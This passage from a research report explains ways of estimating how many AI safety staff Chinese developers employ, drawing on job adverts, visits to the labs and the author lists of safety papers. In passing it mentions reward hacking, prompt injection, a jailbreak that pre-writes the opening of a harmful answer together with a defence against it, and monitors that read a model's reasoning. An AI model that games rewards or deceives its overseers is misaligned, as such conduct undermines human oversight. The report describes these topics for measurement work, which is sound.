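For the other companies, the available leads mostly concern safety measures and don't identify the teams behind them. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, is a good way to find these leads and to check whether a search has missed a reorganisation. Its 15 October issue covered ByteDance's new department and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. The next issue covered limits that Moonshot had placed on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #20*, noted a report from Alibaba on its alignment measures, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content-screening tools.

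Somebody at each company did this work. If it was their main job, the middle count for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba is unlikely to be zero, but it could be two or fifty. The next step is to find the original Chinese document and check whether it names a team or person to search for.

According to Cheng's article, Tencent recruited from ByteDance's data teams over about six months and offered some candidates triple their previous pay. Those people are not safety staff. But if Tencent or another company hired safety researchers from ByteDance in the same way, its safety headcount would rise and ByteDance's would fall, and an analyst who read only the new employer's announcement would miss ByteDance's loss.

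### Accounts from visits to the labs

Visitors can sometimes learn what neither the company nor the press has published. In spring 2026, a group of American and British AI specialists spent nine days at Chinese AI and robotics companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud. One participant's account, *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* (Lingua Sinica), gives no safety headcounts but helps show what sort of safety staff these companies are likely to have.

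Researchers at several labs told the visitors they focused on the practical safety problems of current models. Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when the company had so little computing power. This suggests a low narrow count at Moonshot. It is much weaker evidence about the middle count, because people who dismiss research on superintelligence may still work on stopping Kimi from helping criminals.

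A search for safety teams would miss people who do safety work on other teams. In another conversation, a developer who trained agents at one of the companies said that the main challenge was keeping the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The team's members probably did not have "safety" in their job titles. Whether they belong in the middle count depends on how much of their time they spent on safety. Because the account does not name the company, they cannot be included in the estimate for any particular company.

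The visitors met only a few people at each lab, and the author warned that their hosts were trying to make a good impression. Moonshot staff who wanted to impress foreign AI experts had some reason to talk up their safety work, so their frankness about not valuing it is fairly believable. But the opinions of a few technicians are not company policy, and Moonshot may have safety staff whom the visitors never met.

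Future visitors could learn more from the same meetings by asking narrower questions than "Do you take safety seriously?", which invites a polite answer. An employee who can't discuss headcount may still be willing to say who tests a model before release, which team the testers belong to and whether testing is their main job.

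## Estimating from job postings

All six developers advertise jobs, and an advert usually describes duties in more detail than a survey answer or a news report does. To estimate headcount, an analyst counts the safety adverts open on a given day and then works out how many employees that number implies. A careful count is fairly reliable, but the conversion depends on guesses about hiring, so from the same three adverts one sensible analyst can estimate 5 employees and another 113.

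### Collecting the adverts

The analyst should capture every company's adverts on the same day, because the number of openings can change quickly. For example, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported 17 postings on 24 March. In May DeepSeek began recruiting for a team to build a coding agent, as Liu reported in *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for AI Coding Agent Team*. The research organisation Epoch AI found 47 postings on 23 June. Days later DeepSeek was seeking to at least double the size of each department, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026). It announced about 150 engineering posts in September and was still looking for interns and full-time staff on 1 December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026). Differences between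 DeepSeek's adverts from March and Moonshot's from September would therefore mostly reflect when the adverts were captured.

Reports of the drive give different dates for DeepSeek's promise to double its departments. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), an analysis from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives 15 June. Caixin dates the new openings to late on 25 June, which fits the publication of Xu's *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (2026) just after midnight that night. If the later date is right, Epoch AI counted the 47 postings just before the expansion.

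An analyst should collect postings from the company's own careers pages in every country where it hires. In February 2026, ByteDance had nearly 100 open roles for Seed in the United States alone, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026). An analyst who looked only at the Chinese-language site could have missed them.

Job boards for people who want to work on AI safety are a poor substitute for employers' own postings. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed 39 open safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none at Chinese developers. This gap reflects which employers the board covers, since ByteDance has advertised safety jobs on its own site. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) avoided this problem by taking adverts directly from employers' hiring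 systems on 17 June, but it could include only the eight AI safety organisations whose systems were publicly readable.

Companies delete job postings when they fill a position or change their plans, so the analyst should save each posting's full text, URL, capture date and any publication date. Copies on other job sites can help when the original is gone, but they may stay online long after the company has closed the vacancy. A copy is therefore better evidence that a job once existed than that it is still open.

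The next step is to merge duplicates. DeepSeek's advert for a test-development engineer covered both Beijing and Hangzhou, but another employer might post the same job once for each city. Recruitment campaigns also create duplicates. ByteDance Seed's careers page listed a call for 10 alignment and preparedness researchers as a single item, and ByteDance also advertised work in that department on its English-language job site, with an American salary range. These are almost certainly the same vacancies. A graduate programme and an ordinary advert can also overlap if both offer places on the same team.

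A reasonable rule is to merge adverts with the same team and duties but record how many cities and entry routes each one covered, because an advert open to graduates in three cities is more likely to lead to several hires.

### Classifying by duties

Job titles that contain "security" are especially unreliable in 2026, because developers are hiring people to make models better at hacking. The Strategist found such a job at DeepSeek, called "Code Agent Data Engineer". One specialism, "Cybersecurity Special Project", was for people with "an attacker's perspective" who could write code that exploits software flaws and train agents to find such flaws. DeepSeek preferred candidates with experience in automated vulnerability discovery.

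This job belongs in none of the three counts because its main duty is to give the model a new ability, though a keyword search would flag it as a safety job. The engineers would also design tests of the model's performance, but mainly to measure how well the agent does the work. DeepSeek gave no further details of the project's purpose, so it may include some defensive work.

OpenAI has advertised a job with a similar title but different duties. Its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* would work in the Preparedness team, which forecasts and monitors dangerous capabilities and checks that safeguards keep up with them. This work belongs in the narrow count. Both jobs require someone who understands cyberattacks, so the list of required skills would not distinguish them.

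Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed MiniMax's "AI Security Researcher" job, based in Beijing or Shanghai, under "AI safety & policy". According to the board's AI-written description, the job is meant to strengthen "model cybersecurity capabilities" and use them in real systems. The duties include red teaming, but also vulnerability discovery and penetration testing, in which security engineers break into a system to find its weaknesses. Based on this description, the job is mainly capability work. It would be worth checking MiniMax's original text before excluding the job, because the summary may omit whose systems the researcher attacks and why.

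ByteDance's adverts are clearer. For its Alignment & Preparedness department, ByteDance wanted researchers to train agents to "check authorization, recognize risks, and stop when needed", design training that reduces deception, and build monitors that read a model's reasoning and internal computations. The advert listed experience in AI control, scalable oversight or mechanistic interpretability as an advantage. Most of this work falls in the narrow count. The same advert covers automated attacks to harden models against jailbreaks, which is middle-count work, so an individual hire could fall in either count.

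Other parts of ByteDance also recruit for model safety. ByteDance's *Research Scientist Graduate (Security-Flow)* (2026) advertised a job on an "AI safety and security team" in Flow, the group's AI product unit. The work includes protecting language models from prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document or web page maliciously change the model's behaviour. ByteDance also advertised for an "AI Content Red Team" in its Trust & Safety organisation, to attack the group's models and products before and after launch.

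| Job | Employer and unit | Main duty | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and preparedness researcher | ByteDance, Seed | Makes agents controllable and tests for dangerous capabilities | Narrow or middle |
| Model Safety Analyst | ByteDance, LLM Global Data Team | Designs safety evaluations that guide changes to the model | Middle |
| Security research graduate | ByteDance, Flow | Protects models against prompt injection and leaks of private data | Middle |
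| Content red-team member | ByteDance, Trust & Safety | Attacks models and products to find content risks | Middle if the findings change the model, otherwise broad |
| Code Agent Data Engineer | DeepSeek | Trains agents to find and exploit software flaws | None |
| AI Security Researcher | MiniMax | Improves the model's cybersecurity abilities | Probably none |

These adverts date from different months, and some of the jobs may have closed, so the table is not a count of vacancies in December 2026. It also draws heavily on ByteDance adverts. Neither Epoch AI nor ASPI describes a job at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot or Alibaba with safety as its main duty, but neither set out to find one.

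Some postings will remain hard to classify. The Strategist found that DeepSeek wanted search engineers to deal with "different content ecosystems" in different regions, and inferred that the company would adapt results to local rules. If so, these engineers would do a little content-compliance work, but mainly search. DeepSeek's legal openings could belong in the broad count if the lawyers handle model filings rather than leases.

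For this reason a second person should classify the adverts without seeing the first person's answers. The two should then compare only the adverts that at least one of them marked as safety. Suppose they read 200 adverts and each marks 7, but only 4 are the same. They agree on 4 of the 10 adverts that either of them marked. Their agreement across all 200 would be 97%, because almost all the adverts are obviously for something else, and comparing only their totals, 7 and 7, would show no disagreement.

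An AI model can do the first reading of the adverts. In *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort adverts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and questioned most of the tool's findings. For Chinese adverts, at least one of the human readers should know Chinese, because the meaning of 安全 often depends on the rest of the sentence.

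### Epoch AI's posting studies

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) is based on the largest published collection of this kind. It covers the same six developers as this report and uses their postings to infer their plans for chips, products and sales. DeepSeek accounted for 47 of the postings, about 3%.

Their method of counting locations is a useful model. They divided each advert equally among the cities it listed, so one that listed Beijing and Shanghai added half a posting to each. This way, the city counts added up to the number of postings. Beijing was the most common location, named in 63% of adverts.

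Wu and colleagues published a breakdown of the job adverts by product and research area. It has rows for coding, companion chatbots, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, speech and wearable hardware, but none for safety. The companies may still have had safety openings, but estimating the safety share would require reclassifying the 1,604 adverts. If the share were 1%, there would be about 16 safety adverts across the six companies.

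Epoch AI's earlier study of Western developers, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), gives no separate figure for safety. It covered openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Safety's share could be larger than research's, since a company may list engineers who build safety classifiers under engineering or product.

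Lindsay's study of 708 Western openings has a "Safety/Security" category that combines AI safety with security engineering and content-related trust and safety, and it classifies interpretability and alignment under research. A share based on that category would include corporate IT security staff and leave out most of the people in the narrow count.

### From adverts to a headcount

To turn adverts into a headcount, an analyst can ask how large a team would have to be to need that much hiring. The calculation uses five quantities besides the headcount H:

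- A is the number of safety adverts open on the capture date, after merging duplicates.
- k is the average number of people the company hires through each advert. It is below 1 if the company abandons many searches, and above 1 if it often hires several people from one advert.
- T is the average time an advert stays open, in years, so three months is 0.25.
- g is the team's yearly growth, so a team that grows by half has g = 0.5.
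- q is the share of the team that leaves each year.

If 3 adverts are open on a typical day and each stays open for a quarter of a year, then about 12 appear in a year. In general the number is A/T. Each leads to k hires, so the company makes kA/T hires a year. A team of H people needs gH hires to grow and qH to replace those who leave, or (g + q)H in total. Setting the two equal and solving for H gives:

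**H = kA / ((g + q)T)**

Here are three results for a developer with 3 open safety adverts. All the inputs are hypothetical.

| Case | k | g | q | T | Hires per year | Headcount H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 18 | about 28 |
| High | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 45 | about 113 |

In the middle case, 12 adverts a year with 1.5 hires each bring in 18 people. The team needs to hire 65% of its size each year, so it has about 28 people (18 divided by 0.65). In the low case, the company hires slowly for a small team that doubles every year. In the high case, it fills several posts from each advert within ten weeks and the team grows by only 30% a year, so the same three adverts imply a much larger staff.

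The highest result is more than 22 times the lowest, though none of the inputs is absurd. Between the low and high cases, k triples, g + q falls to a third and T falls by a factor of 2.5, and these differences multiply. Publishing "28" without the range would suggest more precision than the method has. Unless there is other evidence about the company's hiring, "between 5 and about 110" is a fair description of what three adverts can support.

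Chance adds more uncertainty, because even a company that hires steadily will have more adverts open on some days than on others. If adverts appear independently of each other, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8 (95% interval). With the middle inputs, this variation alone gives a range of 6 to 81 people. A team of 28 would have no adverts open on about one day in 20, so finding none on the capture date is weak evidence that a company has no safety staff.

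Repeated captures help with both problems. They average out the daily variation in A, and they let the analyst measure T directly by recording when each advert appears and disappears. A single capture is a poor guide to T, even if the adverts carry publication dates, because adverts that stay open longer are more likely to be captured. Suppose half of a company's adverts stay open for one month and half for five months. The true average is three months, but on a typical day the page will show five long-running adverts for every short one, so the adverts on it will have an average life of about 4.3 months. Using that figure would make the estimated headcount almost a third too low.

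The best evidence for k is a company's own statement of how many people it wants to hire. A safety team's rates of growth and departure are the hardest figures to find. Company-wide rates can be used instead, but a safety team may grow much faster or slower than the company.

The formula fails for a new team because it assumes that hiring has been steady. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. If a company with no safety staff posts its first three adverts, the formula with the middle inputs still gives a headcount of 28. No realistic value of g corrects this, because percentage growth from zero is undefined.

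Seed's new department has the same problem, although it started with transferred staff. Entering its 10 posts as 10 adverts with one hire each, with the middle values for the other inputs, would give an estimate of about 62. Under the formula, 10 adverts that stay open for three months would imply 40 hires a year, but Seed announced only one round of 10.

### Using the safety share of postings

A simpler method needs no guesses about k, g, q or T. The analyst divides the number of safety adverts by the number of all adverts and multiplies the result by total staff. If a developer has 800 employees and 200 open adverts, of which 4 are for safety, the safety share is 2% and the estimated safety headcount is 16.

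This method assumes that the safety team is growing at the same rate as the company, that safety staff leave at the same rate as other staff, and that safety adverts stay open as long and lead to as many hires as other adverts. When all of this is true, the unknown quantities cancel out. Otherwise, the correct estimate still depends on them, even though the calculation leaves them out.

Suppose the 800-person company grows by 30% a year and loses 10% of its staff, so it needs hires equal to 40% of its staff. If its safety team grows by 90% and also loses 10%, the team needs hires equal to 100% of its size, and the correct headcount is 16 × 0.4/1.0, or about 6. If the safety team only replaces people who leave, the correct headcount is 16 × 0.4/0.1, or 64. The method therefore overestimates the size of teams that a company is building up and underestimates the size of those it has already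 built, which could easily reverse a ranking of two developers.

DeepSeek promised to double every department, which might have made it a rare case where safety staff grew in proportion to the company. However, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reports that the roughly 150 posts in the September recruitment were all in engineering, with none in AI research. If DeepSeek's safety specialists are mostly researchers, their number probably grew more slowly than the company that autumn.

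The result also depends on the date of the capture. The Strategist put DeepSeek's staff at fewer than 200 in February 2025, with around 100 added since, so about 300 in mid-2026. With 47 adverts open, each one stood for about 6 employees. If the 17 that Bloomberg reported in March were all the openings DeepSeek had then, and its staff was about the same size, each stood for about 18. One safety advert would therefore have implied three times as many safety staff in March as in June. (Whether DeepSeek had a safety advert on either date is unknown.)

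The adverts and the staff total must also cover the same kinds of job. If a company is hiring many salespeople, the safety share of all its adverts will fall even if its research teams have not changed. For the narrow and middle counts, it is better to divide the number of safety adverts by the number of technical adverts, then multiply by the number of technical staff.

### Adverts, posts and people

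One advert can cover several posts, so counting adverts can underestimate how many people a company wants to hire. Liu reported in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* that the 150 jobs fell into two main categories, backend development and computing systems for agents. If DeepSeek's careers page showed one advert for each category, counting adverts would give 2 instead of 150.

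Counting adverts instead of openings can badly distort the safety share. Suppose a company has 50 adverts, 3 of them for safety, so the share is 6%. If two of the other adverts together cover 150 openings and every remaining advert covers one, the company has 198 openings and the safety share is 1.5%. Analysts should use the number of openings where a company gives it, and should look for it beyond the careers page. The figure of 150, for example, came from a post on X by Cui Tianyi, who leads DeepSeek's agent team.

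Graduate recruitment has the same effect, and Chinese developers rely on it heavily. Campus adverts made up nearly 20% of the open engineering roles that Wu and colleagues found, and the Chinese companies required 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American ones. 心月 reports in *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才* that ByteDance planned to recruit about 30 new PhDs through its Top Seed programme in 2025. Its topics included language models, machine learning systems and speech. If a few of the recruits went on to work on safety, a count of safety adverts would miss them.

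Interns cause an error in the other direction because they leave sooner. A team that always has one safety intern and replaces that person every six months makes two hires a year, which the formula's middle inputs would turn into about three permanent employees. The simplest approach is to leave internships out of A and estimate interns separately. That isn't always possible, since MiniMax offers some of its interns the chance of a permanent job, and DeepSeek advertised its newest agent teams to interns and full-time staff together.

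Some adverts stay open permanently. For example, MiniMax describes its programme for top talent as "Open for applications year-round". A standing advert may lead to ten hires in a year or to none, so its presence on the capture date is not evidence of current demand. If one of the 3 adverts in the middle case were a standing advert that led to no hires, the estimate should fall from 28 to 18. Repeated captures can identify standing adverts, because they remain online months later with the same text.

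Many people get safety jobs without answering an advert. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* notes that employers often don't advertise jobs for people with many years of experience, and *AIS Hiring Snapshot* notes that they often don't advertise jobs they fill through personal networks. These sources mostly concern Western employers, but referrals and direct approaches are common in Chinese technology companies too. Internal transfers don't produce adverts either, and ByteDance used them to staff Seed's new department.

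The formula can allow for unadvertised hires if the analyst has a rough idea of their share. If half of all hires happen without an advert, the middle estimate doubles from 28 to about 55. A team that recruits only through referrals would post no adverts, whatever its size. Lindsay found something close to this at OpenAI, where the alignment team had no public openings.

The main difficulty with ByteDance and Alibaba is that they hire for the whole group, not only for their model labs. Of the four ByteDance jobs in the table above, those in Flow and Trust & Safety are outside Seed, the model lab, so they belong in an estimate for ByteDance but not in one for Seed. Alibaba's 2027 graduate programme covered 13 business groups and companies, including Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen units, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026). Unless the advert for a security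 job in such a programme names the team and describes its work, the analyst should record the job as a possible safety post for the group and leave it out of the count for Qwen.

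## Estimating from the author lists of safety papers

Unlike job adverts, safety papers name people who have already done the work, and the first page usually gives their employers. An analyst can therefore list many of a developer's safety researchers without the company's help. It is harder to estimate how much of their time these researchers spent on safety and how many of their colleagues never appear on a paper.

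The method works better for ByteDance and Alibaba, which have published safety papers, than for Z.ai, which had none in the Future of Life Institute's collection on extreme risks. At any company, it identifies researchers more easily than content reviewers or filing officers, so it is more useful for a narrow or middle count than a broad one.

### Building the list of names

The rules for which paper topics to include should match how broadly the count defines safety work. A paper on jailbreak defences, for example, is relevant to a middle count but not a narrow one. Someone has to read at least the abstracts, because a search for "alignment" also finds papers on matching images to captions.

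Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) shows how much these rules matter. It included only papers on large models or on AI models for scientific research, and warned that this left out many safety papers on smaller models. It found little interpretability research, partly because much of that work uses smaller models. It did include papers on watermarking and deepfake detection. Anyone using this collection for a narrow count would miss some interpretability researchers and have to remove most of the watermarking specialists.

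Counting names over a longer period includes more people, but also more who have since left. If a fifth of researchers leave each year, about 36% of the people on a two-year-old paper will have left (1 − 0.8²). For an estimate dated December 2026, papers from the previous 12 months are a sensible basis, and older papers can supply names to check.

The analyst can find papers on preprint sites, in conference proceedings and on the companies' own research pages. Searching only for company names is unreliable because many databases don't record where authors work. Checking the other papers by each author found so far helps, since these often lead to colleagues. A preprint and its later conference version should count as one paper, but both author lists are worth saving because they can differ.

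The paper's first page lists affiliations, with small numbers linking each name to its institutions. Footnotes and e-mail addresses may show that an author was only visiting. The analyst should copy each unit's name exactly as printed, because "ByteDance Research" and "ByteDance Seed" may be different teams.

Chinese names are hard to match once authors write them in the Latin alphabet. "Yang Liu" can stand for 刘洋, 刘阳 or 刘扬, which are three different names, or for someone whose surname is Yang. These sources help to tell namesakes apart:

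- ORCID gives each researcher who registers a permanent identification number, which stays the same across jobs and spellings. Many people never register or don't keep their record up to date.
- OpenReview, a website that several large AI conferences use to review papers, has author profiles that can include past and present employers with dates.
- Personal homepages often list internships as well as papers, and may give the name in Chinese characters.

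A match on both employer and regular co-authors is much safer than a match on the name alone.

Finally, the analyst separates employees from interns and university partners. About six in ten AI papers involve more than one institution, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), so counting every author of a company's paper as an employee would inflate many estimates. Authors who list only the company are probably employees, and those who list only a university are partners. Those who list both could be interns, visiting professors or students who have just taken a job, and their homepages may show which.

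### Three papers from ByteDance and Alibaba

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) made models forget harmful behaviour by training them away from examples of bad answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also needs examples of good answers, which cost more to collect. In one comparison, unlearning gave better results with 2% of the computing time.

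All three authors gave their affiliation as ByteDance Research in San Jose, California, and used company e-mail addresses. The paper adds three names to a middle count for ByteDance in October 2023, assuming that safety was their main job, but none to a count of staff in China. *The State of AI Safety in China* left ByteDance off its chart of research groups by Chinese city for this reason. It also credited ByteDance's unlearning research to the Responsible AI team, a name that doesn't appear in the paper's affiliations, so someone who searched only for that name could have missed all three authors.

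Yuanshun Yao's e-mail address begins with "kevin.yao", which gives an English name to search for. Yang Liu's begins with "yang.liu01", and the number suggests that ByteDance had more than one Yang Liu.

A more recent ByteDance paper has a mixed author list. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that begin a harmful answer for the model, which then tends to continue it. The paper's defence inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of the answer, which often makes the model refuse to continue. In another version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at that marker and stops the answer if it looks harmful. In tests on open models, this version refused nearly 100% of the time, even when the harmful opening was thousands of tokens (word fragments) long.

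This is jailbreak prevention, so it belongs in the middle count, even though reading a model's internal state resembles interpretability research. The researchers tested models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but listed none from ByteDance. The paper therefore doesn't show whether they normally worked on making ByteDance's products safer.

The third example, Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, has a much longer list. It has 43 authors, according to the reference list of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on another safety classifier, which gives eight names plus "35 further authors".

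| Paper | Names | Company only | Company and university | University only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, October 2023 | 3 | Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu, Yang Liu (ByteDance Research) | None | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2025 | 5 | Andrew Estornell, Xiaojun Xu (ByteDance Seed) | Jiawei Zhang (ByteDance Seed, University of Chicago) | David D. Baek (MIT), Bo Li (University of Chicago, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign) |
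| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, October 2025 | 43 | Probably most, as the Qwen Team is the credited author | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Jiawei Zhang was probably an intern or visitor, because the work was done during a stay at ByteDance Seed, according to a footnote, and the contact address is at the university. The name Xiaojun Xu is on both ByteDance papers. Given the shared employer and field, it very likely belongs to one person, who was still at ByteDance two years later.

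The two papers give five different ByteDance names, four of them probable employees. This doesn't establish that ByteDance had at least four safety researchers in December 2026, because Yao and Liu last appear here in October 2023 and may have left. Estornell and Xu are more likely to be there still, but their paper was 14 months old by December 2026. Current profiles of all four would be better evidence than either paper.

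For Qwen, the uncertainty is mostly about how much time each person spent on safety. The project included classifiers for dozens of languages, a version that checks each token as a model produces it, and safety training for a small Qwen model. The team also built a test set on politically sensitive topics, with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses. Some of the 43 may have done this full time, while others may have helped with translation, data or computing for a few weeks. The total would be 43 FTEs if all of them worked on safety full time, or 4.3 if each spent a tenth of their time on it.

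Comparing the 43 names with the author lists of Qwen's main model reports would narrow this down. Someone listed on all of those reports probably works on models in general, while someone who appears only on safety papers is a better candidate for the middle count. Alibaba's *Oyster-I* paper was written outside the Qwen team, so its names should go on a separate list.

### Contributor lists in model reports

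When a developer releases a major model, it often publishes a technical report with a hundred or more names. These lists seldom show who worked on safety, so an analyst should keep them separate from the author lists of safety papers and use them mainly to check whether someone worked at the company.

DeepSeek is the best-studied case. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, covers the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to January 2025. Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, and used these to determine where each person had studied and worked, how often other researchers had cited them, and whether they had moved between countries.

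They studied where China's AI talent comes from. More than half of the 201 authors with known affiliations had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. The study didn't count safety staff. The figure of 223 combines people from about a year of papers, so it isn't a headcount for DeepSeek either.

DeepSeek's own labels for its contributors are more direct evidence. The January 2024 report on its first language model listed 7 people in compliance, 8 in business, 36 in data annotation and 2 in design. If the compliance team handled model filings and content rules, DeepSeek's broad count was then at least 7. Later reports combined business and compliance staff into one group, "Business & Compliance", which had 18 people in May 2024 and 17 in December, plus one person each time who also did research. If about half of the group still worked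 on compliance, that was 8 or 9 people.

None of the labels refers to safety. The December report lists 148 people under "Research & Engineering", which would include anyone who trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some of the 30 data annotators may also have written examples for safety training. The published list is therefore consistent with a middle count for DeepSeek of zero or of several dozen. OpenAI's o1 system card, which Zegart and Johnston used for comparison, has the same problem. System cards mainly report safety tests, but the 265 listed authors were probably not all safety staff.

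Changes in who is listed as an author can also look like hiring. DeepSeek's author lists grew 81%, from 86 names in January 2024 to 156 in May. But in the January report, DeepSeek thanked annotators and business, compliance and design staff without listing them as authors, while the May list included annotators and business and compliance staff. If the original 86 were all researchers and engineers, the comparable number in May was 107, a rise of only 24%.

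Two versions of the same author list can also differ. For the report on the R1 reasoning model, nine people were on the preprint site's list or the report's own, but not both.

The study also shows the danger of matching names automatically. It lists "current" affiliations for some DeepSeek authors with Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and the healthcare provider Health First. A few of them may have changed careers, but more likely OpenAlex combined the records of different people with the same name. A few such errors may not matter much in a study of 200 careers, but two would be serious in a list of 12 safety researchers.

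The same approach could still help identify safety staff. An analyst could search the 223 names for people who wrote safety papers before or after joining DeepSeek, and check each match by hand. Having written such papers wouldn't prove that someone works on safety at DeepSeek, but it would help the analyst decide whose homepages to read first.

### From names to full-time equivalents

Suppose the search finds 20 people at a developer over one year, after the analyst has removed the university partners. Five are full-time safety staff, 8 are interns, and 7 work in post-training and helped with one safety paper each. (All of these numbers are hypothetical.) The analyst gives each group a weight for the share of the year that its members spent on safety:

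| Group | People | Weight | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Interns | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Post-training staff | 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20 | | 10.4 |

The weight of 0.5 fits interns who work full time for six months. If half of the eight interns came in spring and half in autumn, four were present at any time, as in the table. If all eight came in summer and left before December, they would add nothing to an estimate for 1 December, and the total would be 6.4.

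Other plausible weights for the same list give totals from about 7 to 16 FTEs. The total is about 7.4 if each intern counts as 0.25 and each member of the post-training staff as 0.05. It is 15.8 if the interns stayed all year and the post-training staff spent 40% of their time on safety.

A headcount by main job would give 5 people for the same list, or 13 if it included the interns and all eight were there on the date in question.

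Authors' homepages can improve the weights. An intern's page may give exact dates, and an engineer's publication list may show one safety paper among fifteen on coding. But the number of papers alone is a poor guide to time, because someone may spend a year on one difficult project, while a manager may spend a few weeks in total commenting on ten papers.

### Estimating how many people the list misses

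Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, can also estimate how many safety researchers are missing from an author list. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second sample and see how many have marks. If most do, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

The two samples could be the company's authors on papers from two halves of a year. If n1 people are in the first sample, n2 are in the second and m are in both, the estimated total is:

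**N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1**

Suppose the first sample has 12 people, the second has 10, and 4 are in both. The first sample includes 4 of the 10 people in the second, so it seems to cover about 40% of the staff, which gives an estimate of 12/0.4 = 30. The added ones in the formula correct for a tendency to overestimate from small samples, and lower the result to 13 × 11/5 − 1 = 27.6, or about 28. The two samples contain 18 different people, so about 10 are missing.

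If 8 people were in both samples, the estimate would be 13 × 11/9 − 1, or about 15, and the analyst would already have seen 14 of them.

These estimates have a margin of error even if everything else is right. The usual formula for the variance is (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m)/((m + 1)²(m + 2)). With an overlap of 4, the standard error is nearly 7 people and the 95% range is about 18 to 41. The range starts at 18 because that many people have already been seen. With an overlap of 8, the range is only 14 to 17.

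The method makes three assumptions that don't hold for research teams: everyone has the same chance of appearing in each sample, appearing in one sample doesn't affect the chance of appearing in the other, and nobody joins or leaves between the samples.

**Co-author groups.** Researchers repeatedly publish with the same colleagues. A company might have 30 safety researchers in two teams of 15, only one of which publishes much. If samples of 12 and 10 people both come from that team, about 8 people will be in both (12 × 10/15), and the formula gives 15, which is the size of that team alone. If each sample instead came from a different team, nobody would be in both, and the formula would give 142. Such an overestimate could happen at Alibaba if an analyst used the Qwen3Guard authors as one sample and the Oyster-I authors as the other.

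Turnover raises the estimate, because people who leave after the first sample can't appear in the second, which shrinks the overlap. Suppose a team always has 28 members, but half of them are new by the time of the second sample. Only about 2 people will then be in both samples, and the formula gives about 47. Taking both samples from the same few months reduces this error, but makes them more likely to include several papers from the same project.

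An engineer who maintains safety filters and never writes papers can't appear in either sample, so the formula estimates only the number of people who might publish. If 28 safety staff might publish and another 20 never do, the true total is 48, but collecting more papers won't reveal the other 20.

Mistakes in matching names also change the estimate. In the example with an overlap of 4, treating two different people called Yang Liu as one would raise the overlap to 5 and lower the estimate from 28 to 23. Missing a real match would reduce the overlap to 3 and raise the estimate to 35.

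The two ByteDance papers are too small a sample for a reliable estimate, even though the result seems a reasonable size for a safety team. Each paper has three people with a ByteDance affiliation, and Xiaojun Xu is on both, so the formula gives 4 × 4/2 − 1 = 7. The papers are also two years apart, and one of the six entries is probably an intern. The result depends on a single shared author, and would have been 11 if Xu had not been on the second paper.

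Capture-recapture is more useful when the samples come from different kinds of source, such as paper authors and people whose professional profiles mention safety work at the company. Even then, the estimate is best used as a check on other methods. If fewer than about five people appear in both samples, it can show little more than that the list is probably incomplete.

### Why paper counts are not staff counts

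Concordia AI also counts how many safety papers Chinese researchers publish. *The State of AI Safety in China* found an average of nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. Its 2026 edition, released in July with an interactive website, counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives these figures and also reports that 20 of 28 key research groups were at universities and that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten.

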